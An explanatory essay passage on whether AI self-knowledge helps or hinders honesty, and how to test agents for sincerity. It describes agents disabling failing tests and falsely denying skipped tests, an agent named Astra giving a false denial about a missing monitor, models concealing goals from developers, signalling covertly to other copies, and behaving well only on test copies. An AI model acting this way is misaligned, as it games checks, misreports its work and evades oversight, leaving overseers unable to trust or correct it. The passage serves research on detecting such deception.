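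Training can also break the connection between what a model knows about itself and what it reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training that makes models report their internal signals faithfully, and acknowledges that reversing the training objective could produce deceptive models. The reply is therefore partly right, since sincerity and self-knowledge can go together, but a developer has to show that they still do after each round of training.

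### Does self-knowledge make deception easier?

Some researchers worry that better self-knowledge would make an insincere system more dangerous. A system has to register a fault, and have some idea of when people could notice it, to conceal that fault selectively. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* raises the possibility that a model could recognise where its goals differ from its developers' and learn to conceal the difference. Naphade and colleagues add that a model that recognised its own writing style could use it to pass signals unnoticed to other copies of itself.

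Self-knowledge could also interfere with inspection. Some models can detect changes to their activations in concept-injection experiments, so researchers who alter a model's internals to test it can no longer assume that it won't notice. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also warns that methods for improving introspection could make false self-reports more convincing, and recommends treating self-reports as a supplementary signal in safety-critical work.

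The obvious reply is that a system isn't safer because it lacks self-knowledge. The software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests knew nothing about itself. An agent that disables failing tests without being aware of the habit does just as much damage as one that is aware, and a lie detector won't catch it because its denials are sincere. *Did you lie?* suggests it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them even if it were honest.

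Ignorance might still rule out one kind of danger. The same researchers suggest that the worst misbehaviour may require a model to keep track of its goal across many sessions, so that it can pursue a consistent plan without getting caught. That would be difficult for a model that didn't know its goal. This is an advantage, but a developer could hardly secure it on purpose. A coding agent must know whether it is working on the live database or a test copy to take proper care, and the same information would allow it to behave well only when it is working on the test copy.

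### Testing for sincerity

Truthful answers are poor evidence of sincerity when the agent has nothing to gain by lying. A better test would give the agent something to lose by telling the truth, and vary whether it believes its answer can be checked.

Engineers could collect 100 jobs in which the agent skipped a test and later relied on that fact, for instance by avoiding a feature it had never tested. The agent would see that a complete log existed in a randomly chosen half of the jobs, while in the rest the log would appear to be missing, though the engineers had kept a copy. The engineers would then ask the agent whether it had run every test. If it admitted the omission in 45 of the 50 jobs with a visible log and 30 of the 50 without one, the gap would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Ignorance couldn't easily explain such a gap, because the agent had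 the same information about the skipped test in both halves.

Equal results would be weaker evidence. With 45 admissions in each half, the true gap could still be about 12 points, and an agent that suspected a test might be honest in both halves. The engineers could also repeat the questions after removing any penalty for admissions. If admissions rose, the agent had been concealing something it could report. If they stayed low, the agent might not have known, or it might habitually deny such things.

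OpenAI plans to investigate its own incidents by comparing paired tasks, rerunning agents from the same point and probing their activations, according to Help Net Security. Reruns would help show whether Astra's false denial was a slip. An agent that gave the same denial in 2 of 100 reruns would need a different remedy from one that gave it in 90. Probes could help establish whether the information about the missing monitor was still active when Astra answered.

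All these tests depend on somebody secretly knowing the right answer. Nobody can independently answer some questions, such as whether an agent has a goal it has never acted on. For those, the company can only extrapolate from how honest the agent was when it wrongly believed that nobody could check.
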